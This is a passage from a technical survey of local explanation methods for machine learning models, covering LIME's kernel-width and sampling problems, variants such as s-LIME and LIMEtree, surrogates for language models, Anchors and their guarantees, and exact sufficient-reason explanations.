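With the wide kernel, most of the copies outside the range lie below it, so being inside the range is associated with a higher output. With the narrow kernel, the copies cluster around 0.5, which is closer to the top of the range than to the bottom. Most of the copies outside the range then lie above it, so being inside is associated with a lower output. At a width of 0.69, the effects of the copies above and below the range cancel out, and LIME assigns no importance to the model's only feature.

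In general this happens when

σ² = s² · (x − m) / (m − μ),

where μ and s are the feature's mean and standard deviation, m is the middle of the range, and x is the input's value. The right-hand side is positive only if m lies between μ and x, so many inputs have no such width.

Garreau and von Luxburg also showed the effect experimentally. Their model was 10x₁ − 10x₂, and it ignored eight other features. At a width of 1, LIME gave x₁ a weight of about 11.4 and x₂ about −4.1, although the slopes are equally steep. At a width of 0.53, only x₂'s weight disappeared. They advise against reading much into the sizes of the weights.

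Their analysis measures the distance between the copies' actual values, while the software by default compares the lists of ones and zeros, so these widths do not carry over to it directly. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), the same two researchers analysed the default version. They found that LIME still explained linear models well, giving no weight to unused features. But for models that divide the inputs into regions, as decision trees do, they found artefacts that can make the explanation misleading.

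A surrogate can also be wrong about the input it is meant to explain. The original input contains every component, so a user can check for this error by adding all the weights to the constant term and comparing the sum with the model's output. For "This is not bad." the equal-weight surrogate gives 0.7 and the narrower one 0.87, while the model gives 0.9. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that using more copies does not generally remove this error, even when the model is linear.

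### Kernels that are too narrow

A narrower kernel makes a surrogate more local but does not guarantee that it fits the model well. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) varied the kernel width for a random forest that classifies wines. When they cut the width from the default of 0.75 to 0.1, every weight became zero. When they raised it to 100, the ranking of the features changed. For the two wines they plotted, the surrogate explained at most about 60% of the variation in the forest's outputs at any width.

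The zeros come from how LIME makes its copies. A component is either present or absent, so even the closest copy differs from the original by a whole component. When the kernel is much narrower than that gap, it puts nearly all its weight on the original, a single point that a constant can fit perfectly. In the two-word model, the surrogate's weights approached 0.8 and 0.5 instead, but only because that fit was exact, whereas LIME's software adds a penalty on large weights. When the altered copies hardly count, this penalty pushes the surrogate's weights to zero.

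Gaudel and colleagues' fix, s-LIME, allows components to be partly present. For an image, it multiplies each patch's pixel values by a random number between 1 − σ and 1, so a small σ darkens the patch only slightly. For a table, it adds a little random noise to each value. Every copy counts equally, and a smaller σ produces copies closer to the original instead of discarding distant ones. As σ approaches zero, the weights approach the model's gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each component.

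They compared the two methods by R², using the σ that gave each method its best average score.

| Model and data | LIME | s-LIME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet (image network), small photographs | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| VGG16 (image network), handwritten digits | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| ResNet (deep network), FordA time series | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Network with one hidden layer, re-arrest data | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Random forest, re-arrest data | 0.30 | 0.30 |

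R² somewhat overstates the quality of s-LIME's explanations, since any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough region. A better test is whether the explanation finds the features that a readable model uses. For a logistic regression on the re-arrest data, s-LIME found all of these features and LIME found 52%.

A very local s-LIME explanation of a random forest is correct but uninformative. The forest's output is constant over small regions and jumps between them, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. s-LIME does not apply to text at all, because a word cannot be partly present.

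The best width also varies from input to input. For ResNet on another set of time series, it was 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02 for three different inputs. On the models where Gaudel and colleagues knew the right features, the width with the highest R² tended to find the most of them. This is a good reason to choose the width by R² and report the score with the explanation.

### Surrogates that describe the whole model

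A LIME explanation can look local while mostly describing the model's overall trend. For tabular data, LIME draws its perturbed copies from the spread of the whole dataset, regardless of where the explained input lies, so only the kernel makes the result local. With a wide kernel, distant copies outweigh nearby ones in the fit.

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, tested LIME on 1,000 points in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. They trained a random forest to separate the crescents and used LIME to explain three predictions in different places. The forest's boundary bends sharply, so the three local boundaries should point in different directions. But LIME produced three lines with similar slopes, close to the line that best separates the whole dataset.

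To measure the problem, they drew new points uniformly from a small ball around the explained input and checked how well the surrogate agreed with the forest there. They scored this agreement by AUC, the chance that the surrogate ranks a random point from one class above a random point from the other, where guessing gives 0.5.

They also tried another sampling method, which expands a sphere around the input until it finds a point that the model puts in the other class, then draws all its copies from around that point. The surrogate therefore learns the part of the model's boundary nearest the input.

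| Data | LIME | LIME with a narrower kernel | Sampling at the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Popularity of news articles | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Laugel and colleagues tuned the narrower kernel for each dataset, but it helped very little outside the crescents and made results slightly worse on the tennis data. So the problem is mainly where the copies are, and reweighting them afterwards does not fix it. The evidence covers only random forests, though. The new method also explains something different, namely what would flip the decision. This is useful to someone refused credit but may be uninformative for an input far from any boundary.

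### Copies that look like nothing real

LIME learns about a model by giving it altered inputs, and the results depend on how those inputs are altered. Sokol and Flach (2020) tested this in *LIMEtree* with a photograph that Inception classified as an Eskimo dog with 83% probability. They hid everything except the patch LIME had ranked most important. When they filled each hidden patch with its average colour, as LIME does, the probability of "Eskimo dog" was still 77%. With black patches instead, it was 9%, and the network gave "Siberian husky" a higher probability.

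The fill also changed LIME's explanation. With average colours, the two most important patches had weights of 0.41 and 0.33. With black, their weights were 0.30 and 0.33, which reversed their order.

Filling a patch of an image with its average colour often removes very little information. A patch of snow filled this way is off-white and still looks like snow. Sokol and Flach take this as a reason to doubt Ribeiro and colleagues' conclusion that snow mattered in their wolf and husky pictures. But this bias should make snow look less important than it is, so LIME is more likely to miss a model's reliance on snow than to report it falsely.

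Using black as the fill also hides the importance of dark patches. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that, for a linear model with a black fill, the weight of a patch is the sum of its pixel values, each multiplied by the model's coefficient for that pixel. A patch that is already black therefore has zero weight, however large the coefficients are.

A program can delete a word from a text without putting anything in its place, and Sokol and Flach consider text less prone to this problem. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) disagree in *LIME-LLM*, arguing that random deletion often produces invalid text unlike anything the model normally sees, which weakens the surrogate. Their method instead fills the gaps with fluent replacements and controls the changes to isolate each feature's effect. They report significant improvements over LIME on three tasks: judging grammar, classifying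 sentiment and detecting hate speech.

They are probably right about the broken text, especially for a model that judges grammar, since deleting almost any word can make a sentence ungrammatical. But they scored the explanations against words that people had marked as important, which rewards a method for agreeing with people even though the model may rely on something else.

A model can behave differently on perturbed inputs than on real ones, so relying on LIME alone can mislead an auditor.

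### Different runs, different explanations

Because LIME draws its copies at random, two runs on the same input can list different features. *ABLE* (2025), which proposes another local method, counts an explanation as stable only if it holds both across repeated runs and after a small change to the input.

*CLIMAX* (Nanavati and Prasad, 2023) measured how much explanations varied between runs on four datasets, three of them medical. It explained each of ten inputs 20 times and compared the top five features from every pair of runs. Each pair's score was the number of features the two lists shared, divided by the number of distinct features across both lists. For example, two lists of five with four features in common score 4/6, or 0.67.

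Most copies of an input may get the same class as the original, and a surrogate can learn little about a boundary from copies on only one side of it. Nanavati and Prasad's method therefore first balances the copies so that every class has enough of them. Balancing made the explanations more consistent than those of LIME and two of its more stable variants on all four datasets. However, one way of balancing duplicates copies in the rarer class, which they admit adds no information.

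The simpler fix is to make more copies. In Garreau and von Luxburg's analysis, the random error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many queries. A narrow kernel increases the error because fewer copies carry most of the weight. Gaudel and colleagues cite earlier work that found this trade-off between a narrow kernel and a low random error, and used it to choose a width.

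Fixing the random seed also makes every run identical, but Sokol and Flach rightly say this gives only an illusion of stability. Even real stability is no evidence of fidelity. The equal-weight fit to the two-word model used all four combinations of the two words, so it would be the same every time, but it is still off by 0.2 on each combination.

### Local trees

A linear surrogate cannot express how "not" changes the effect of "bad", even with more copies and a better kernel. A small tree can do so by testing for "bad" and then, if "bad" is present, testing for "not". Its three leaves output 0.4, 0.1 and 0.9, which match the model exactly.

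Sokol and Flach's LIMEtree replaces LIME's linear model with a regression tree that splits on whether a component is present. One tree predicts the probabilities of several classes, so the user does not have to compare separate explanations for each class. The tree grows until it reaches a level of fit the user has chosen.

An input with d components has 2ᵈ possible copies, so a tree with 2ᵈ leaves can store the model's output for each one. That is 256 leaves for an image with eight patches and over a million for one with twenty. Sokol and Flach therefore suggest that users merge patches into a few meaningful parts first.

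For smaller trees, they also offer a guarantee that takes less compute. Among the copies that reach each leaf, they find the one with the fewest patches hidden, run the model on it, and store the result in the leaf. The tree is then exact for that copy, but not necessarily for the others that reach the same leaf.

Their main example is a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball, which the network labelled "tennis ball" with over 99% probability. LIME gave the patch with the ball by far the largest weight. The full tree showed something more complicated:

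| Patches visible | Network's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Ball and patch 1 only | Tennis ball, 90% |
| Ball and patch 6 only | Tennis ball, 66% |
| Everything except patches 1 and 6 | Golden retriever, 91% |
| Everything except the ball | Golden retriever, 98% |

Patch 1 contains the ball's white stripe. In these copies, the network classifies the picture as a tennis ball when the main part of the ball and at least one of the two other patches are visible, but a list of weights cannot express the "at least one" condition.

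A tree with 256 leaves is too large to read, so the user queries it instead, for example to find which patches are enough to produce the label "tennis ball". The tree matches the network perfectly only on copies of the image with patches hidden, so any problem with the fill also affects the tree. If black patches distort the network's predictions, the tree will reproduce the distorted predictions.

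### Language models

Local surrogates are harder to fit to large language models than to classifiers. A classifier returns a probability, which LIME can predict directly, but a language model returns text, often different text each time it is given the same prompt. The researcher has to decide how to turn a change in the text into a number and how to measure how close one prompt is to another.

*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) uses Word Mover's Distance to compare both prompts and outputs. Word Mover's Distance represents each word as a point in space, with similar words close together. The distance between two texts is the least total movement that turns the words of one into the words of the other. gSMILE deletes or replaces words in the prompt, measures how far the new output is from the original, and fits a linear model that predicts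 this shift from the words still present. Altered prompts closer to the original get more weight in the fit. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) also uses Word Mover's Distance to compare prompts.

This improves on LIME's kernel, which treats the removal of any word as an equally large change. But the surrogate predicts how much the output changes, not how it changes, so a word that makes an answer more polite and a word that makes it false could get the same weight. gSMILE also discards altered prompts whose effect on the output is not statistically significant, which reduces noise but removes the best evidence that a word does not matter.

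Dehghani and colleagues tested gSMILE on GPT-3.5, Claude 2.1 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, all of which are now well behind the best models. They report the best fidelity for Claude 2.1 and the most consistent outputs for GPT-3.5. They also measure what they call faithfulness, the correlation between the explanations' scores and the models' published benchmark results. This is a strange test because a perfectly accurate explanation of a bad model would count against the method. Three models are also too few for a correlation to mean much.

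*LAMP* (2025) defines "near" in terms of the model's stated reasons. It asks a language model to classify a text, give a probability, and list the factors behind the answer with a weight for each. It then changes those weights slightly and fits a surrogate to how the probability changes. The result shows whether the stated reasons and the answer change together, but not whether those reasons produced the answer.

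In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that the definition of output similarity matters. They adapted LIME to find which sentences of a prompt influenced one sentence of the response, and built two versions. One predicts how much the probability of the original sentence drops when parts of the prompt are missing, which requires access to the model's probabilities. The other needs only text, and scores how much worse the newly generated response gets.

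They ran both versions on a task in which a model writes a biography from a list of facts. As a rough reference, they used a program that matches the words of each output sentence to the facts. The text-only version's top choice was among the program's best matches 94% of the time, compared with 17% for the version that uses probabilities.

These figures do not show which version is better, because word matching is not ground truth for what influenced the model. A fact could lower the probability of an exact wording without changing what the model goes on to write. But both versions are LIME, and someone who used only one would not know how much the answer depended on the choice of version.

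Rezaee and colleagues' main proposal replaces the linear surrogate with a neural network that scores how well a prompt and a response fit together. A second network uses those scores to pick out the influential sentences. They tested the scoring network on 500 cases, checking whether it scored the prompt sentence that led to a response above a distractor on the same topic. When trained only to distinguish GPT-4o mini's responses from those of people and other models, it was right 57% of the time, barely better than guessing. When also trained to match parts of prompts to parts of responses, it reached 95%. So a surrogate can learn a model's general style and still be almost useless for identifying which sentence mattered. However, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the test cases, so the test shows that the network can recognise a sensible connection, but not that GPT-4o mini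 used it.

The faithfulness test uses the target model itself. It gives the model only the selected sentences and checks whether the original statement still appears in the response, then removes those sentences from the prompt and checks whether the statement disappears. The score is the difference between the two results. This is much closer to a measure of fidelity than agreement with another explanation method is, but it still relies on shortened prompts, and a language model may respond to a prompt with obvious gaps in ways it never would to a complete one.

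## Anchors: rules that almost guarantee a prediction

An anchor explains a prediction with a rule instead of a list of weights. For the sentence "This is not bad.", the rule could be "if a text contains 'not' and 'bad', the model calls it positive". The rule covers only texts that contain both words, so a reader knows where the explanation applies. LIME's weights don't show where they apply, which is largely why Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) developed these rules in *Anchors*.

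### Precision and coverage

Let f be the opaque model, x the explained input, and D the perturbation distribution, from which the method draws altered inputs z. A rule A is a set of conditions, with A(z) = 1 if z meets all of them and 0 otherwise. Its precision and coverage are

prec(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) given that A(z) = 1 ),

cov(A) = P( A(z) = 1 ).

A rule's precision is how often the prediction stays the same when the rule holds, and its coverage is how often the rule holds. A rule is an anchor for x if x satisfies it and its precision is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. If several rules qualify, they prefer the one with the highest coverage.

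For "This is not bad." in the two-word model, with every possible copy of the sentence counting equally, some of the candidates are:

| Words that must be present | Precision | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1/4 | 1 |
| "not" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "bad" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "not", "bad" | 1 | 1/4 |
| "is", "not", "bad" | 1 | 1/8 |

The last two rules are both anchors, and {not, bad} wins because it covers more.

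An anchor lists words that are enough for the prediction, which may not be the words that affect the output. The two-word model scores the review "A bad film" at 0.1. Deleting "bad" raises the score to 0.4, and LIME gives the word a weight of −0.3. But both scores count as negative, so every shortened copy keeps the original class, and a rule with no conditions has a precision of 1.

The perturbation distribution depends on the kind of data. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues replace words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. For tables, they keep the values that the rule fixes and take the rest of the row from a real example. For images, they keep the superpixels in the rule and paste another picture over everything else.

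One example is a model that answers questions about a photograph. Asked "What animal is featured in this picture?", it answered "dog", and the anchor for that answer was the single word "What". The model also answered "dog" to "What floor is featured in this picture?" A list of weights might also have ranked "What" highly, but the rule makes the flaw much easier to recognise.

### How the search works

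The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features, so the algorithm builds rules one condition at a time instead of searching them all. It estimates each rule's precision from samples, because computing it exactly would require running the model on every input that satisfies the rule.

The algorithm starts with the empty rule, which applies to everything. In each round it makes candidate rules by adding one more condition that x satisfies. For "This is not bad." the first candidates are {This}, {is}, {not} and {bad}. The algorithm must then find the most precise candidates with as few queries to the model as possible.

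Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines whose average rewards are unknown. Each candidate rule is an arm. Pulling the arm means drawing an altered input that satisfies the rule and running the model on it. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches f(x) and 0 if not, so an arm's average reward is the rule's precision.

An existing algorithm called KL-LUCB decides which arms to pull. It keeps an estimate of each rule's precision along with a lower and an upper confidence bound, which it calculates from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. To find the single best rule, it repeats these steps:

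1. Find the rule with the highest estimated precision.
2. Among the other rules, find the one with the highest upper bound.
3. Draw one sample for each of these two rules and update their bounds.
4. Stop when the second rule's upper bound exceeds the first rule's lower bound by no more than a tolerance ε.

This concentrates the queries on the rules that could still be best. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's precision is within ε of the highest among the candidates. Ribeiro and colleagues used ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

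To become an anchor, the best candidate must also pass a second test, which compares its precision with τ. The rule passes if the lower bound on its precision is above τ and fails if the upper bound is below τ. If τ lies between the bounds, the algorithm keeps sampling. For example, suppose τ is 0.95. A rule with a true precision of 0.95 would produce 59 matches in a row less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048), so even a perfect rule needs around 60 queries to pass. A rule with a precision just above 0.95 needs far more.

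Keeping only the best rule in each round would be risky, because a bad early choice could not be undone. Suppose a model classified a text as positive if it contained both of two words or neither. For a text with both, requiring only one of the words gives a precision of 1/2, the same as having no requirement, so precision in the first round would not help identify the right words.

The full algorithm therefore uses beam search, which keeps the B best candidates in each round and extends all of them. Ribeiro and colleagues used B = 10. When a candidate passes the test against τ, it replaces the best anchor so far if its coverage is higher. The algorithm also drops any candidate whose coverage is no higher than the best anchor's, because adding conditions cannot increase coverage. In the two-word example, {not, bad} passes in the second round, and the search then discards {is, not, bad} without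 testing it.

The search always ends, since a rule that fixes every feature of x has a precision of 1. Beam search can still miss the anchor with the highest coverage if all the shorter rules leading to it drop out of the beam.

### What the guarantee covers

If the search returns a rule, its precision is at least τ with probability at least 1 − δ. This is a stronger guarantee than LIME provides, but it holds only for the perturbation distribution. A rule with a precision of 0.95 on sentences with randomly replaced words may have a different precision on sentences that people write.

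An anchor can also have exceptions. With τ = 0.95, up to one in twenty inputs that satisfy the rule can get a different prediction, and these may all be of one kind, such as applicants over 60. Setting τ to 1 would not rule out exceptions if the rule is checked only by sampling, because a finite sample can miss a rare one. A rule with no exceptions is called a sufficient reason, and showing that a rule has none requires a proof.

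*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in theory, allowing any exceptions can make an anchor uninformative. The paper calls an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on a random set of other inputs. For decision trees of unlimited depth, it proves that an anchor with a precision below 1 rules out nothing. Such a tree can put each of the other inputs in its own tiny leaf, with any label, and still have exactly the stated precision over the anchor's whole region. Anchors become informative if the tree's depth is limited or if the precision is exactly 1.

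The theorem weakens claims about what an anchor guarantees more than claims about what it makes likely. The awkward tree in the proof depends on knowing the other inputs in advance. If someone instead draws new inputs from the perturbation distribution, about 95% of those that satisfy the rule will get the same prediction, by the definition of precision. An anchor is therefore decent evidence about typical inputs, but a particular applicant who satisfies the rule cannot be sure of the result.

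### Tests with simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested anchors on three tables of data, using them to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, whether a released prisoner will be re-arrested, and whether a loan will go bad. For each task, they trained a logistic regression, a set of 400 boosted trees and a small neural network. A simulated user then used one explanation to predict the model's output on test inputs.

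Users can tell when an anchor applies, but not when a LIME explanation does, so the researchers simulated two kinds of LIME user. The naive user applied LIME's linear model to every test input. The selective user made a prediction only if the linear model gave a probability above a threshold. They tuned that threshold on the test data, which no real user could do, until the selective user was as precise as the anchor user. All figures are percentages.

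| Data and model | Precision, anchors | Precision, naive LIME | Coverage, anchors | Coverage, selective LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income, logistic | 95.6 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| Income, trees | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Income, network | 95.6 | 79.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| Re-arrest, logistic | 95.8 | 76.6 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| Re-arrest, trees | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Re-arrest, network | 93.4 | 65.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
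| Loans, logistic | 99.7 | 80.2 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
| Loans, trees | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |
| Loans, network | 96.7 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

The anchors roughly met the 95% precision target, falling slightly short in two cases. The comparison with naive LIME overstates their advantage, because LIME's explanations are only meant to hold near one input and the naive user applied them everywhere. The comparison with the selective user is fairer in that respect, and that user covered more inputs than the anchor user in five of the nine cases. However, the right threshold varied from 67% to 91%, and a user who had to guess it would lose some precision or coverage.

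The main weakness of anchors is low coverage. For the network that predicts re-arrest, an average anchor applied to about one person in ninety. A well-chosen set of anchors can cover much more. Ribeiro and colleagues adapted submodular pick to select anchors that together cover as many inputs as possible. For the re-arrest trees, ten anchors chosen this way covered about half the test set, compared with 4.8% for an average single anchor. In a 2016 paper on an earlier version of the method, they found that two rules covered 65% of an income dataset and 81% of a hospital readmission dataset.

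### The study with 26 users

The human test also examined whether people could predict what a model would do on new inputs. The 26 participants were students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. For the income and re-arrest models, they first saw ten predictions without explanations, then predicted the model's output for ten random inputs. They saw one explanation and later a second, and after each they again predicted the output for ten random inputs. They also predicted a model's answers to 20 questions about each of two photographs, before and after seeing explanations.

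Participants were told to answer only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Precision is the share of their answers that were right, and perceived coverage is the share of questions they answered.

| Task | Explanations | Precision, LIME | Precision, anchors | Perceived coverage, LIME | Perceived coverage, anchors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 1 | 68.3 | 100.0 | 89.2 | 43.1 |
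| Income | 2 | 89.9 | 87.4 | 78.5 | 62.3 |
| Re-arrest | 1 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 55.4 | 24.6 |
| Re-arrest | 2 | 72.9 | 95.8 | 63.1 | 45.4 |
| Photograph 1 | 1 | 57.5 | 93.0 | 71.5 | 31.9 |
| Photograph 2 | 1 | 76.3 | 98.9 | 54.2 | 27.3 |

Anchors led to much higher precision in four of the six rows. LIME led to slightly higher precision in the other two, re-arrest after one explanation and income after two. On the first photograph, people with a LIME explanation were less precise than people with no explanation, who scored 61.5%. People also predicted faster with anchors, taking 4 to 19 seconds per prediction compared with 9 to 38 with LIME.

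But people with anchors answered far fewer questions. Multiplying precision by perceived coverage roughly gives the share of all questions that people answered correctly, and that share is higher for LIME in every row. After one explanation of the income model, LIME users got about 61% of all questions right and 28% wrong, while anchor users got 43% right and none wrong. For re-arrest, people with one anchor got only 24% right, compared with about 53% for people with no explanation, who answered more often.

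Which explanation is better depends on how much a wrong guess matters. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that precision must come first, since people who are often confidently wrong about a model don't really understand it. That seems right for an auditor, but someone who wants a rough idea of the model might prefer to make more guesses. In a poll, 21 of the 26 participants preferred anchors. The study was small and run by the method's inventors, but other groups have since tested anchors on people.

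### Long rules and conflicting rules

An input close to the model's decision boundary may need a very long anchor, because changing almost any feature changes the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a married blue-collar worker whom the model predicted to earn more than $50,000, with a probability of 0.57. The anchor fixed nine of his twelve features, including his age range, race and country, so it applies to hardly anyone else. It reveals little about the model except that he was a borderline case. They concede that LIME may be more useful here.

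Two anchors with different predictions can also apply to the same input, even when each has perfect precision on its own perturbation distribution. In the two-word model, {bad} is an anchor for "A bad film", since deleting words never makes that review positive. {not, bad} is an anchor for the positive prediction on "This is not bad." But that review also satisfies {bad}, which predicts negative.

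Ribeiro and colleagues expected conflicts to be rare, because anchors are precise and submodular pick favours rules that overlap little. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) repeats the 2018 experiments on tabular data and reports conflicting anchors in every case. Its test counts a conflict if any valid combination of feature values could satisfy both rules, even if nobody in the data has those values, so the conflicts are possible but a user might rarely meet one.

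If two anchors do conflict, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest raising the precision threshold. However, a higher threshold made anchors longer and reduced their coverage when *ReasonX* (2026) compared them with rules from a decision tree that imitates the model. The tree's rules were longer than the anchors on average, but they were also more precise and covered more inputs.

### Unrealistic pictures

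Pasting one photograph over parts of another produces images unlike the model's usual inputs. Some altered versions of a beagle picture showed the dog's features underwater or on a human body. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that such images gave some insight but do not allow comparisons between pictures.

In *GANchors*, David, Keane and Noh (2019) filled in the missing parts with a generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce realistic images. They tested it on ten handwritten digits, each divided into 15 segments. The average anchor shrank from 4.2 segments to 1.63 and precision rose from 0.982 to 0.993, but an explanation took 1.62 minutes instead of 0.08.

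The realistic filling may by itself have made the anchors smaller and more precise, so these changes are not necessarily an improvement. If a segment contains a curve found only in 2s, the generator completes the picture as a 2, and the classifier recognises it. The segment then counts as sufficient even if the classifier responds to some other part that the generator drew. David and colleagues acknowledge this problem. An anchor may depend on nonsense in the background when the filling comes from pasted photographs, or on what usually goes together in real images when the filling is realistic.

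### Repeated words and easy predictions

For text, the standard software differs from the published method. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) found in *A Sea of Words* that, by default, the software has a 50% chance of replacing each word outside the rule with an "unknown word" placeholder. It also looks for the shortest precise rule instead of the one with the highest coverage, which it often cannot compute.

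This sampling can drop a repeated word from the explanation even though the model requires it. Suppose a model calls a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!" the anchor is correctly {very, good}. If "very" appears four times, the chance that at least one copy remains is 1 − 1/16, or 0.94, which is below the threshold of 0.95, so the anchor still has to include it. With five copies, the chance is 1 − 1/32, or 0.97, so {good} is enough by itself and "very" drops out. Lopardo and colleagues saw this happen in most of 100 runs of the software. LIME avoids it by deleting all copies of a word together.

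Most of their other results are reassuring. For a linear classifier that counts words, they showed that an idealised version of the search, which checks every possible rule, picks only words that favour the prediction. It adds words in order of influence, measured by the model's coefficient for the word times a weight for how rare the word is, and stops when the rule is precise enough.

The real software follows this pattern less closely. Lopardo and colleagues compared the software's anchors with the same number of top-ranked words for logistic models trained on three sets of reviews. They measured the overlap with the score Nanavati and Prasad used for repeated runs of LIME, which is 1 when the two lists are identical.

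| Positive reviews explained | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Those the model scored below 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The scores are lower for all reviews because many of the predictions are easy. If the model is very confident, changing its answer takes many deletions, and many short rules are precise enough. The software then picks one of these rules more or less at random. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, point out that the software was not designed to return the best anchor. The anchor it returns can even include words that the model ignores, which the idealised search would leave out.

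A similar pattern appeared in neural networks of 3, 10 and 20 layers when the network's gradient replaced the linear coefficients. For predictions scored below 0.75, the overlap was between 0.68 and 0.83. Anyone with access to the gradient could therefore approximate the anchor without the slow search. These networks used word counts, though, so the result may not extend to models that use word order.

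Anchors can leave out important words even when the search works perfectly. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, used a model that classifies a review as positive if it contains "good", or both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gave weight to each of them, while the anchor was just {good}, because that is the shortest sufficient rule. The anchor therefore doesn't show readers that "not" and "bad" together would also have been enough for a positive prediction.

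### Reusing old rules

The search can be slow because every comparison between candidates requires more queries to the model. On IMDB film reviews, Lopardo and Garreau measured an average of 34 seconds per anchor, compared with 0.7 seconds for LIME, even though they were explaining only a logistic regression. For a large language model, the same search can take many minutes, and each query can cost money.

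*MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) saves time by starting from an old rule instead of an empty one. While explaining an input, the program stores an unfinished rule with a precision of about 0.8, which is broader than the final anchor and so easier to reuse. When a new input is similar to one in memory, the program replaces each condition in the stored rule with the closest match in the new input. For example, a rule based on "best" in one positive sentence might become a rule based on "nice" in another. The program then adds conditions until the rule's precision reaches the usual threshold of 0.95. If nothing in memory is similar enough, it runs the normal search.

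| Model and task | Seconds, normal search | Seconds, reusing rules | Speed-up | Reduction in samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest, income | 8.51 | 4.02 | 2.11× | 54% |
| Neural network, income | 0.23 | 0.12 | 1.87× | 51% |
| Boosted trees, income | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1.76× | 46% |
| Random forest, sentiment | 32.10 | 18.92 | 1.69× | 32% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), sentiment | 513.06 | 58.70 | 8.74× | 87% |
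| YOLOv8, images | 61.34 | 31.91 | 1.92× | 47% |

The speed-up was largest for Llama, where queries take up most of the time. On Gemma 2, a smaller language model, it was 4.56× for sentiment and 2.91× for sorting news articles by topic.

The anchors get slightly worse in exchange. For Llama, average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09 and average length rose from 4.34 to 5.39 words, because a translated rule sometimes contains a condition that is unnecessary for the new input. On Gemma's sentiment task, coverage fell from 0.17 to 0.13. Precision stayed nearly the same for Llama, as expected, because the program keeps adding conditions until the rule passes the test.

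But that test was much looser than the one in 2018. Yu and colleagues set δ to 0.6, which they describe as the default, while Ribeiro and colleagues used 0.05. Taken literally, a δ of 0.6 means a returned rule needs only a 40% chance of having a precision of at least 0.95, instead of a 95% chance. Both searches in the comparison used the same setting, so the speed-ups are fair, but at 0.05 both would need more queries, and explaining Llama would take longer than 59 seconds.

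## Rules that suffice without exception, and how long they get

Anchors allow some exceptions, but a sufficient reason has none. It is a set of the input's feature values that fixes the model's prediction whatever the other features are. It is also minimal, meaning that dropping any one of the values would allow the prediction to change. If x_S stands for the input's values on a set S of features, the condition is

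f(z) = f(x) for every input z with z_S = x_S.

An anchor only requires f(z) = f(x) to hold with probability at least τ. Logicians call a sufficient reason a prime implicant, and Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva call it an abductive explanation in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2019).

A sufficient reason must hold for every input, which matters even in the two-word model. {bad} was a perfect anchor for "A bad film" because the altered copies only had words deleted. But adding "not" to the review makes it positive, so "bad" does not suffice. The only sufficient reason is the absence of "not", an odd but correct explanation of a negative review, since the model never classes a text without that word as positive. Unlike anchors, sufficient reasons for opposite predictions can never apply to the same input, because the model would then have to put that input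 in both classes.

Ruling out every exception can make a rule much longer. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) note in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* that a one-feature rule can be 99% precise even when the only exact rule lists every feature. For example, suppose a loan model uses twenty yes/no questions. It approves anyone who answers yes to the first, unless exactly one of the other nineteen answers is no. For an applicant with twenty yeses, the rule "yes to the first question" is 99.996% precise. But changing any one answer gets the applicant rejected, so the sufficient reason contains all twenty.

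### Dropping features one at a time

The standard algorithm starts with all the input's features and tries to drop each in turn. At every step, a solver looks for a counterexample, which is an input that has the same values for the remaining features but gets a different prediction. The algorithm drops the feature if there is no counterexample and keeps it otherwise.

Take the earlier model that classes a review as positive if it contains "good", or both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, the steps could be:

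| Word to drop | Words still fixed | Counterexample | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "good" | "not", "bad" | None | Drop |
| "not" | "bad" | Text with only "bad" | Keep |
| "bad" | "not" | Text with only "not" | Keep |

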